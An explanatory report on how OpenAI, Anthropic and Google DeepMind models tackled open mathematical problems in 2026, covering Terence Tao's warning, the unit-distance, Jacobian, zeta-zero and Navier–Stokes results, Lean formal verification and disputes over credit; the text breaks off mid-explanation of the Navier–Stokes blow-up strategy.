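# OpenAI, Anthropic and the race to solve open mathematical problems: Terence Tao's warning of September 2026

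## Background: open problems, proof checkers and the two companies

In September 2026 Terence Tao warned that artificial intelligence companies were using up the good open problems in mathematics faster than anyone could find new ones. Tao, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, holds the Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* calls him "arguably the best-known mathematician alive today". His warning carried more weight because he likes the technology. He spent months of 2025 testing a Google DeepMind system on 67 problems, and Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes him as perhaps the most prominent advocate of AI's usefulness to mathematicians.

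Tao's warning followed a summer of announcements about AI and mathematics. On May 20 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that one of its models had refuted a conjecture from 1946. On August 1 it announced ten more results. By early September its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had reported a major improvement on decades-old work around the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 question about prime numbers. On September 7, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that they had solved several problems about fluid flow with help from AI models, including OpenAI's. Twelve hours later, according to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a more famous question in the same family, which it had taken up a week earlier after hearing a rumor. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison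 (2026) reposted on September 9, Tao wrote that good problems were "being mined in a non-renewable fashion" and that a rumor about someone's project was now enough to set off a huge AI effort to finish it first.

### Problems, conjectures and counterexamples

An open problem is a mathematical question that nobody has answered. Many open problems are conjectures, statements that someone has good reason to believe but no one has proved. A proof shows that a conjecture is true, while a single counterexample, a case in which the statement fails, is enough to show that it is false. If a conjecture covers infinitely many cases, no finite number of confirming examples can prove it.

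The Hadamard conjecture is one example of an open problem. It says that a Hadamard matrix, a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places, exists for every size divisible by four. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper from a team led by Google DeepMind, gives 668 as the first size for which nobody knew whether one existed. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists a matrix of that size among the AI-assisted finds of August 2026. The find settled that case, but the conjecture is still open.

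The conjecture that OpenAI's model refuted in May concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős conjectured that this number never exceeds n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows, so the number of pairs would rise only slightly faster than the number of points. Disproving the conjecture requires a method for constructing ever larger sets of points with too many unit distances. The model found one using algebraic number theory, which no one had successfully applied to the question before.

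Few people need to know how many unit distances a set of points can have. Mathematicians value such a problem for the methods they have to invent to solve it, and for the other uses of those methods. Within days of the May announcement, others had used related techniques on further problems, and four mathematicians went on to disprove another long-standing Erdős conjecture for the real numbers. This is why mathematicians have treated the solution of a famous problem as a sign that understanding has grown, and a problem nobody can solve as a sign of where understanding stops. That inference was safe as long as people did all the solving, since a person could hardly reach the answer without learning something on the way. Tao's worry is about what happens when people no longer do all the solving.

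### The Erdős list and the Millennium list

Most of the problems in the AI companies' announcements carry no prize and are not well known outside their specialty. Two collections of problems are better known, and both come up repeatedly in this report.

Erdős was a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of questions in papers and letters. He often offered prize money, from $10 up to thousands of dollars for problems he thought hard or important. He died in 1996, and a foundation in Iowa has promised to honor the prizes. The questions were scattered across more than 1,000 papers. In early 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website, at first for his own use. Many were vague, so Bloom had to choose the most sensible version of each. He hoped that modern methods would solve the obscure ones and leave a core of hard problems that could "demonstrate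 the limits of our knowledge", as Quanta Magazine quotes him. In August 2025 he added a comment section, which attracted amateurs, students and professionals such as Tao. A year later the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones.

AI developers adopted the list as a benchmark because no one had collected the problems anywhere else. The problems also suited language models, since they come mostly from number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where the models do comparatively well. They range from minor puzzles to questions that experts have failed to solve for decades, so a model of almost any strength can solve at least one.

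The Millennium Prize Problems are a much shorter list of seven, named in 2000 by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offered $1 million for each. Before September 2026 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in the early 2000s. Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, which contains four statements, A to D. Under the first two, a smooth flow stays smooth, and under the other two, it can break down. Proving any one of the four solves the problem.

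### How a model searches for a proof

A language model is a neural network trained on a vast body of text to produce more text. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, companies have also trained these models for about two years by reinforcement learning, in which the models learn through extensive trial and error on tasks that include thousands of mathematics problems.

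An AI model's first answer to an open problem is usually wrong, so people have worked out ways to get better ones. Liam Price, a hobbyist in his early twenties, would ask a chatbot for a solution, give it to a fresh copy to check, and repeat the exchange until the checks turned up no more objections. He and Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, also found that GPT-5.2 made little headway if they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they presented problems as easier than they were. Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, checked the answers himself when working on an optimization problem, discarding the errors and feeding the correct parts back to the model. After about 12 hours of work over three days, he had a proof of a simplified version of the problem.

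Companies automate the same loop. Google DeepMind's Aletheia generates a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, checks it and revises it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* credits it with solving four open Erdős problems without human help, out of 700 it tried. Repeated attempts help because success is partly luck. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a trial of five models on 68 open Erdős problems, with a budget of $300 per problem. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. In further runs, two of the conjectures were solved in only one attempt out of three.

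The largest efforts use many agents at once. An agent is a model that can run code, look things up and exchange messages with other agents. Anthropic's work around the Riemann hypothesis used about 60 agents for a day and a half, according to Axios' *AI is changing math*. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a far bigger search. Staff divided the agents into groups and gave the groups different versions of the problem. Some tried to prove that flows stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they break down. Agents could send messages only within their own group. Later, the staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful partial results from each group and share them with the others. When about 100 agents solved an easier problem, on fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them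 that solution as a starting point. The group that found the proof had roughly 10,000 agents running at a time. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and reached the proof about 88 hours after the launch. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

The agents found the mathematics, but people chose the target, moved the agents around and decided when to pool results. People also helped write up the August results, whose solutions cost far less to find, about $2,000 in all. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that staff turned the model's arguments into manuscripts with the model's help. The model then did the last step, formalization, which means rewriting a statement and its proof in a language that a computer can check.

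### What a proof checker certifies

That language is nearly always Lean, which a programmer named de Moura released as open-source code in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Lean is both a programming language and a proof checker. At its center sits a small program, the kernel, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and axioms. Nobody has to trust whoever or whatever wrote the proof, a point that Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, give as a reason why the system suits AI. A complete Lean theorem can be as short as this:

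```lean
theorem no_largest (n : Nat) : ∃ m : Nat, n < m := by
  exact ⟨n + 1, Nat.lt_add_one n⟩
```

The first line states that for every natural number n there is a natural number m greater than n. The second line proves this by giving n + 1 as the larger number and citing a library fact that n is less than n + 1. The kernel certifies that the second line proves the first. If someone replaces the second line with the single word "sorry", Lean still reads the file but warns that the proof is missing. Open problems are written in Lean the same way, with "sorry" where a proof would go. The *Formal Conjectures* collection holds 1,642 of them.

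The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that Lean can check whether a theorem has a valid proof, but human readers must judge what the theorem means. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as proofs by someone trying to cheat. For high-stakes cases, it recommends a tool that compares the proved theorem with a trusted, separately written copy of the statement.

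Errors usually occur in the first line, which states the problem. Natural numbers in Lean have no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a statement that uses subtraction can change its meaning. Someone can also leave out a condition. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five widely used collections of Lean problems and found 398 defects that a machine could confirm, including false statements and statements that were true only because their conditions contradicted each other. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have corrected 291 mistranslations. Sometimes the original English is at fault. Barreto submitted a machine-checked proof for Erdős problem 728, but according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the wording on Bloom's site was too loose for anyone to tell whether the proof settled the question Erdős had meant. A second proof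 was needed to resolve the problem.

In September, OpenAI avoided part of this problem by taking its formal statement of Navier–Stokes from *Formal Conjectures*, with only cosmetic changes, instead of writing its own. People still argued about whether the statement captured the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI's proof lets a smooth outside force act on the fluid, which the official wording allows, but Scientific American noted that many experts picture the problem without one. Lean cannot settle which version is the right one.

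A proof can pass a proof checker and still be hard for people to read. The proof of problem 728 first existed as Lean code, and someone then had to write a version mathematicians could follow. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that an AI system's formalization of the prize-winning proofs about the densest packing of spheres ran to about 200,000 lines.

Lean also does not check whether a result is new or whose ideas it uses. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted what he believed was the first solution to an Erdős problem by a language model working on its own. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question himself in 1977. Lean would still have accepted a formal version of the proof. Credit became a more contentious issue in 2026. Both the OpenAI team and Buckmaster and Alpöge relied heavily on a strategy that two mathematicians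 in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed. Each of the August results came with a Lean certificate, but Scientific American found many experts frustrated by the nearly 250-page paper that presented them, and the magazine judged the paper's academic rigor far below human standards.

### The models, and who could use them

Anthropic's strongest models in this period were named Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. In April 2026 the company described Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from general release, citing its large jump in capability. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both built on the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had filters to block risky requests, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to approved partners for defensive cybersecurity. US export controls forced both offline on June 12, according to Anthropic's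 *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable returned to the public on July 1. The Riemann work came from a separate research version of Claude that Anthropic had not released.

OpenAI's GPT‑6 Astra was still an internal model when it produced the August results. It was released to a limited set of organizations on September 3 and to paying users over the following days. Its price was the same as that of Claude Fable 5 and its update Fable 5.1, as Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, noted on the day of release. OpenAI had been training a successor since August 28, which it did not name publicly but called "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". The successor found the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra formalized it in another 17 hours.

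Until the spring, hobbyists and students using publicly available chatbots had produced most of the new AI solutions on Bloom's site. This surprised Bloom, given how interested the companies were in the site. From May on, the results that made headlines came from models that outside mathematicians could not use.

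## The results each company announced from May to August 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic alternated in announcing results from May to August 2026. Epoch AI, the group behind *FrontierMath Erdős*, dates the first three announcements to May 20, July 19 and August 1. Anthropic announced its result on the Riemann zeta function later in August.

| Date | Company and model | Problem | Settled or improved | Form of proof | Stated cost | What the rival did next |
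|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 20 | OpenAI, unnamed internal model | Erdős's unit-distance conjecture | Settled (false) | Prose proof, with outside mathematicians checking it | None | Within days, Anthropic staff reported a proof by Claude Mythos |
| July 19 | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | Jacobian conjecture | Settled (false) in three or more dimensions | An explicit formula, with computer checks a day later | None | OpenAI published results on ten other problems 13 days later |
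| August 1 | OpenAI, internal version of GPT‑6 Astra | Ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science | Some settled, some improved | 249 pages of manuscripts, with Lean proofs | About $2,000 in tokens for all ten | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic stated that Fable solved five of them within 24 hours |
| August | Anthropic, unreleased research version of Claude | Share of the zeta function's zeros that obey the Riemann hypothesis | Improved, from 41.6% to 67.2% | Paper, with a Lean proof | 31 million output tokens, no dollar figure | OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution in September |

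### Unit distances: OpenAI's proof and Anthropic's

The unit-distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946, is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by rescaling the grid so that many of its longer diagonals have length one, which gives n^(1+C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. The term C/log log n shrinks to zero very slowly as n grows.

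Erdős believed that nothing could do much better. Mathematicians have stated this belief in two versions, and the difference matters for comparing the two companies. In the strict version, the upper bound is Erdős's own formula, n^(1+C/log log n), with some fixed C. The looser version is the n^(1+o(1)) bound from the background section, which allows any extra term in the exponent that shrinks to zero.

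In *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, OpenAI (2026) announced that, for infinitely many n, there are sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) unit distances, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero. Because δ does not shrink as n grows, this disproves both versions of the conjecture. The model's proof gave no value for δ. Will Sawin of Princeton soon showed that δ can be 0.014, far larger than the roughly 6 × 10⁻³⁸ given by the simplified proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). The true growth rate is still unknown. Senger (2026), in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, notes that the best proven upper bound is still n^(4/3), from 1984.

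The construction uses the fact that the complex number 3/5 + 4i/5 has absolute value one, so adding it to any point of the plane moves that point by exactly one unit. A set of points has many unit distances if many such numbers each move most of its points to other points in the set. In Erdős's grid, these numbers come from the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi with a and b whole, which provide a limited supply. OpenAI's model instead used number fields, which are larger number systems built by adding roots of polynomials to the fractions, and let the size of the field grow without limit.

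A large field of the right type can be laid out as a lattice, a regular array of points, in a space of f complex dimensions. The construction keeps the lattice points inside a bounded window and projects them onto a single complex coordinate, which is an ordinary plane. If every coordinate of a lattice element has absolute value one, adding that element to a point moves the point's projection by one unit. Suppose the window holds n points, where n is about A^f, and each has about B^f partners at distance one, with A and B constant and B greater than one. Then each point has about n^δ partners, where δ = log B / log A. The hard part is keeping A and B fixed as f grows, which requires an infinite sequence of fields whose lattices do not thin out. Number theorists had known since the work of Golod and Shafarevich in the 1960s that such sequences exist.

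The ingredients were already known, but according to Alon and colleagues, letting the degree of the field go to infinity was new in this problem. They suspect that most experts believed the conjecture, which would have given them little reason to look for a counterexample. The turning point in the model's recorded reasoning is the remark "Number fields deserve a closer look." The model's argument used several prime numbers to produce the elements of absolute value one, but Sawin noticed after reading it that a single prime was enough.

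OpenAI said the model was general-purpose, not trained specifically for mathematics, and that staff were testing it on a batch of Erdős problems. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof. The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then improved the exposition with the help of Codex. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* quotes Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who wrote that it was the first result an AI had produced on its own that was exciting "in itself, as opposed to as a leading indicator". Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American, for *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

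Anthropic engineer Sholto Douglas responded within days, writing on X that Claude Mythos could also solve the problem, with a "cute, simple proof". According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, isolated copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, each received the problem and worked out possible approaches. One copy then summarized the approaches and passed them to further copies, which worked independently. Anthropic published a version of the proof that another of its models, Opus 4.7, had written up. The isolation matters because OpenAI's proof was already public. Even so, whoever set up the run knew that the conjecture was false, which OpenAI's staff had not known, and knowing whether a conjecture is true or false saves a great deal of searching.

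Litt called the result "a bit worse" than OpenAI's. The published proof, *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent*, gives a weaker bound. Like OpenAI's proof, it uses an infinite sequence of number fields, but its window must grow with the degree d of the field. The number of points is then roughly d^(4d), while the number of partners per point is only about (log d)^(d/4). The second grows so much more slowly than the first that the gain in the exponent of n shrinks to zero. The final bound is n^(1 + c·log log log n / log log n). This is more than Erdős's formula allows for any C, so the strict conjecture fails. The exponent still approaches one, however, so the looser conjecture would have survived if this had been the only proof. According to The Decoder, Mythos reportedly found OpenAI's solution as well.

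Alpöge then wrote a one-page disproof of the strict version, deliberately giving up the stronger bound to use more elementary tools. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* formalizes this disproof in Lean. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Harmonic's Aristotle did the work together in one working day, June 11. OpenAI's proof took more effort to formalize. The version in *Beyond the Library* (2026) has 14,831 lines of Lean, and an independent one has about 33,000. Both assume two older theorems without proof.

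### The Jacobian conjecture: a counterexample anyone can check

On July 19, during the World Cup final, Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on X. Ott-Heinrich Keller had posed the problem in 1939, and Stephen Smale put it on a list of 18 problems for the twenty-first century. Alpöge, who is also at Harvard, found the counterexample with Claude Fable 5, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Fable was on sale to the public, so this time outsiders could use the same model.

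The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which take a list of n complex numbers to another list of n numbers using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of a map is computed from its partial derivatives. If it is not zero at a point, the map can be undone near that point, because nearby inputs give different outputs. The conjecture says that if the determinant is the same nonzero constant everywhere, the whole map can be undone by another polynomial map. This is easy to see with one variable, because a polynomial whose derivative is a nonzero constant has the form ax + b, which can be undone by solving y = ax + b for x.

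Alpöge's map has three variables and three outputs:

```
f1 = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
f2 = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
f3 = 2x − 3x²y − x³z
```

The map refutes the conjecture if two different inputs give the same output and the determinant is constant. The first condition can be checked using only fractions. At (0, 0, −1/4), nearly every term is zero, and the output is (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), the product xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. Then f1 is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, f2 is −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and f3 is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, so the output is again (−1/4, 0, 0). The point (−1, 3/2, 13/2) also gives this output. The map therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) to three different points.

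The determinant is easy to find at the origin, where the map behaves like (z, y, 2x) and the determinant is −2. Showing that it is −2 everywhere takes a page of algebra or a few lines of Python:

```python
from sympy import *
x, y, z = symbols("x y z")
F = Matrix([
    (1 + x*y)**3*z + y**2*(1 + x*y)*(4 + 3*x*y),
    y + 3*x*(1 + x*y)**2*z + 3*x*y**2*(4 + 3*x*y),
    2*x - 3*x**2*y - x**3*z])
print(expand(F.jacobian([x, y, z]).det()))   # prints -2
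```

The proof was so short that nobody had to wait for referees to check it. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that others had verified it by the time Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London woke up the next morning. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed it on July 20 in Isabelle, a proof checker independent of Lean, and Lean versions appeared the same day. The Isabelle paper also notes that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question.

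The map can be checked without understanding why it works. When multiplied out, the determinant could have had terms up to degree 18, so 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term had to cancel. A typical polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so a blind search would have been very unlikely to find the map. Tao's blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), published two days after the announcement, explains why the map works, building on a geometric account that others had already given.

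The explanation relies on multiplying polynomials. Multiplying a linear expression in two variables, s and t, by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, any of which can serve as the linear expression, so multiplication sends three inputs to the same output. If the linear and quadratic parts share no root, they remain distinguishable after a small change to the cubic, so the map can be undone locally. Both properties still hold when the map is restricted to a suitable three-dimensional slice. Tao calls it a "miracle" that this slice is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space.

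The three points in the check above follow from this picture. In Tao's coordinates, the output (−1/4, 0, 0) stands for the cubic s²t − t³/4, which factors as t(s − t/2)(s + t/2). The first coordinate of each input is the coefficient of s in the chosen linear factor, after Tao's normalization. Choosing t gives 0, choosing s − t/2 gives 1, and choosing s + t/2, which the normalization turns into −s − t/2, gives −1.

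Other mathematicians quickly took the idea further. Gallagher had an infinite family of counterexamples one day after Alpöge's post, and Speyer had a geometric explanation on July 23, according to Gao's *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026). Gao then built examples in every dimension above two in which a typical output comes from as many inputs as one likes. Van den Essen, who wrote a standard book on the subject in 2000, gave a method that needs little machinery in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). The conjecture in two dimensions was still open as of November 2026, according to *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026).

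### OpenAI's ten results of August 1

OpenAI's next announcement came 13 days later and covered ten problems at once. The company chose problems on which, by its account, nobody had advanced the main result for at least ten years. In the order in which OpenAI listed them, the results are:

1. Sphere packing. New upper limits on how densely equal balls can fill a space of many dimensions.
2. Error-correcting codes. Much lower ceilings on how many codewords a code can have if any two must differ in a given number of places, with similar limits for points spread over a sphere.
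3. Non-sofic groups. The first group, meaning a mathematical description of a set of symmetries, that cannot be approximated by shuffles of a finite deck of cards.
4. Connes's rigidity conjecture. A disproof of the idea that certain groups can be recovered from an algebraic object attached to them, their von Neumann algebra.
5. Arithmetic circuits. New lower limits on how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute the permanent, a relative of the determinant.
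6. Quantum games. A proof that if two separated players who share quantum states cannot win a game for certain, their chance of winning many copies at once falls exponentially.
7. The closest vector problem. A proof that finding the lattice point nearest to a given point is hard even if a rough approximation will do.
8. Ehrhart's conjecture. The largest volume of a convex body whose center of mass is the only point with whole-number coordinates inside it, in every dimension.
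9. Multicolor Ramsey numbers. A new lower bound that resolves Erdős problem 183.
10. Extremal graph theory. Results on how many links a network can have while avoiding certain patterns, which resolve Erdős problems 146 and 180.

The ninth generalizes a fact about groups of people. Among any six people, some three all know one another or some three are all strangers. Equivalently, if every two of six points are joined by a red or a blue link, there must be a triangle of one color. Five points are not enough to force one, and with three colors the number needed is 17. The question is how fast the number needed, R(k), grows with the number of colors, k.

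Doubling gives a lower bound. If a colored network has no one-color triangle, two copies of it can be joined by linking every point of one to every point of the other in a new color. This creates no triangle in the new color, because two of its three corners would lie in the same copy, where that color does not appear. Each extra color therefore at least doubles the number of points that can be linked without a one-color triangle, so R(k) is greater than 2^k. The upper bound comes from taking any point and finding the most common color among its links. If the network has no one-color triangle, the points at the other ends of the links in that color cannot be joined to each other in the same color, which leaves one color fewer for the links among them. R(k) is therefore at most about k times R(k − 1), and so grows no faster than the factorial 1 × 2 × … × k, up to a constant.

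Those bounds are far apart. Mathematicians wanted to know whether R(k) stays below C^k for some fixed number C. OpenAI's model proved that R(k) eventually exceeds C^k, however large C is.

OpenAI's page gives roughly $2,000 as the cost of the "total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems". That means all ten problems together, or about $200 each on average. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) interprets the figure the same way, while Willison took it to be less than $2,000 for each problem. OpenAI calculated the figure at the public token rate for an older model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, because Astra had no public price at the time. It covers only the search for solutions, not the manuscripts or the Lean proofs. Willison pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI knew how many other problems the company had spent money on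 without success. If there were hundreds, $200 greatly understates the cost of finding a solution, because it leaves out the failed searches.

OpenAI could have spent far more on the ten problems. *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs* quotes someone, evidently at the company, who regretted that none of them was a Millennium Prize problem "(yet)" and added that little had been spent on each one.

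OpenAI had reason to be careful about proof after October 2025, when Kevin Weil, then its vice president of science, claimed that GPT‑5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The model had in fact found solutions in published papers that Thomas Bloom had not known about. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it. This time each result came with a Lean proof with no gaps, and Bloom called the batch "big news", ranking it above the unit-distance result he had helped verify. The complaints in August were mostly about scholarship, and Scientific American put them most bluntly in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

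Alpöge said that Fable had solved numbers 4 to 8 within 24 hours. If the numbers follow OpenAI's order, those are Connes's conjecture, the two results on computation with circuits and lattices, the one on quantum games, and Ehrhart's conjecture. Alpöge works for Anthropic, and OpenAI had already put its proofs online, so the claim is strong evidence of Fable's ability only if the model could not consult those proofs. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk as saying that both Fable and OpenAI's public model Sol had proved the existence of non-sofic groups (number 3) in an ordinary chat window.

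If these reports are right, models already on sale could have produced several of the August results before OpenAI's announcements, but nobody had asked them to. Epoch AI cautions that nobody systematically compares models on the same problems, so nobody knows when they first became able to prove results like these. Announcing a result first is therefore weak evidence that a company has the better model.

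### Anthropic's result on the Riemann zeta function

In August, Anthropic announced an improvement on an old bound, which came out of a failed attempt at something larger. The Riemann zeta function takes complex numbers as inputs, and those that make it zero, called its zeros, carry detailed information about how the prime numbers are spread out. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on the vertical line where the real part is 1/2. Nobody had proved it by August 2026, but mathematicians had shown over several decades that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie on the line. Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the figure to 67.2%.

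Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked the model to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. It tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, then mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going". In the second session, the model used about 60 subagents and ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros. It also downloaded 54 papers to check that the result was new, and had its subagents prove it again from scratch.

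The new bound combines two lines of research. Since 1973 mathematicians had studied the zeros with Hugh Montgomery's methods, which assumed that the Riemann hypothesis was true. Aryan, and later Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, found ways to drop that assumption. Claude combined their work with a 2000 paper by Bombieri. In outline, it set up a quadratic form, which can be pictured as a large symmetric table of numbers. Zeros on the line contribute positive directions to this form, and zeros off the line contribute negative ones. Claude then needed a lower limit on the number of positive directions.

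A textbook inequality shows how to get such a limit without finding individual zeros. If the eigenvalues of a symmetric table add up to a positive number S, and their squares add up to Q, then at least S²/Q of them are positive. Number theorists can estimate sums like these from the primes. In Anthropic's account, the bold step was to treat the positive and negative directions together in one space.

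Alpöge and Ralph Furman, both mathematicians at Anthropic, validated the argument. Two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper on short notice, and Claude and another Anthropic employee produced a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Axios that the work showed AI doing "interesting mathematical research" rather than solving problems people give it. His description seems fair, since nobody had asked Claude for this bound.

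Even a proof that 99% of the zeros lie on the line would leave room for infinitely many exceptions, so the 67.2% result was easy to oversell as two thirds of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. An expert quoted by Scientific American saw "no pathway" from these approaches to the full hypothesis, and Anthropic did not expect one either.

### Google DeepMind's part

Before either company's summer announcements, Google DeepMind's systems had reached medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Around the time of OpenAI's May announcement, DeepMind reported that an AI-assisted system using the proof checker Lean had solved nine Erdős problems, in addition to the four solved by Aletheia. The Decoder wrote that a language-model purist would find this less impressive because the proof checker does part of the work, but added that Claude Code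 is not a bare language model either. Building the checker into the search is an advantage for mathematicians who want to know whether a proof is correct.

None of the nine drew as much attention as the unit-distance and Jacobian results, and the public exchange of claims and replies that summer was between OpenAI and Anthropic. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had joined in once before, when he called Weil's October 2025 claim embarrassing. Google DeepMind also contributed the *Formal Conjectures* collection, which its rivals could use.

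## Navier–Stokes: how a rumor became a race in September 2026

The rivalry of the summer turned into a quarrel in September, over equations that engineers use to design aircraft and forecasters use to predict the weather. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to a moving fluid. For a fluid that has the same density everywhere, they are:

```
∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f
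div u = 0
```

Here u is the velocity of the fluid at each point and time. The left side of the first line is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. One part, ∂u/∂t, is the change in velocity at a fixed point. The other, (u·∇)u, arises because the parcel moves to a place where the flow is different. On the right, −∇p is the push from high pressure toward low pressure, and νΔu is the fluid's internal friction, where ν is the viscosity. The last term, f, is any outside force, such as gravity or a propeller. The second line means that as much fluid enters any small region as leaves it. Dropping the friction term gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity.

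The term (u·∇)u can make a flow speed itself up, while friction slows it down. A simple model with one number, x, illustrates both effects. If x starts at 1 and grows at the rate x², it equals 1/(1 − t) at time t, so it reaches 10 at t = 0.9 and becomes infinite at t = 1. If friction subtracts 2x from the growth rate, x shrinks toward zero instead. Predicting the outcome for a fluid is much harder, because a blow-up has to happen at ever finer scales, where friction is strongest.

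### Why the outside force matters

In Fefferman's official description of the prize problem, statements A and B involve no outside force. Statement A is that, in unlimited space, every smooth starting flow that dies away fast enough at a distance stays smooth forever. Statement B is the same claim for flows that repeat in every direction. Statements C and D are about breakdown in the same two settings, but they allow a force. Proving C requires finding a smooth starting flow and a smooth force for which no smooth solution lasts for all time.

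A and C could therefore both be true. A blow-up without a force would prove C, because the rules permit a force of zero, and would also disprove A. A blow-up that needs a force proves C but leaves A open. OpenAI's September proof establishes C and D. According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, the experts who picture the problem without a force had assumed that adding one made no difference to whether a blow-up occurs, so some of them could regard the solution as a loophole.

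An easy way to get a blow-up with a force is to take any flow whose speed becomes infinite, put it into the equation, and define f as whatever makes the two sides equal. But f then usually becomes infinite too, and the prize problem requires it to stay smooth. The hard part is finding a flow in which the enormous terms cancel exactly enough to leave f smooth.

Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, his former student in Madrid, worked out how to attempt this. Most of their colleagues were using computers to find a likely blow-up and then bound every numerical error, an approach that began in 2013 when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated a fluid in a cylinder with its two halves spinning in opposite directions. Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 dissertation introduced methods that need no computer. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Córdoba likes to joke,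 "I don't use AI: I have Luis." By 2023 the two had a blow-up for the Euler equations with a rough force. In June 2026, *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* (Howlett, 2026) still reported new results that seemed to favor human methods over AI.

Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explains the Madrid strategy with an abstract equation, N(u) = f, where N stands for the law of motion. Suppose someone already has a slowly varying flow, u_lo, that solves the equation with a force f_lo. The next step is to add a small, rapidly oscillating correction:

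```
N(u_lo + u_hi) = f_lo + f_hi
```

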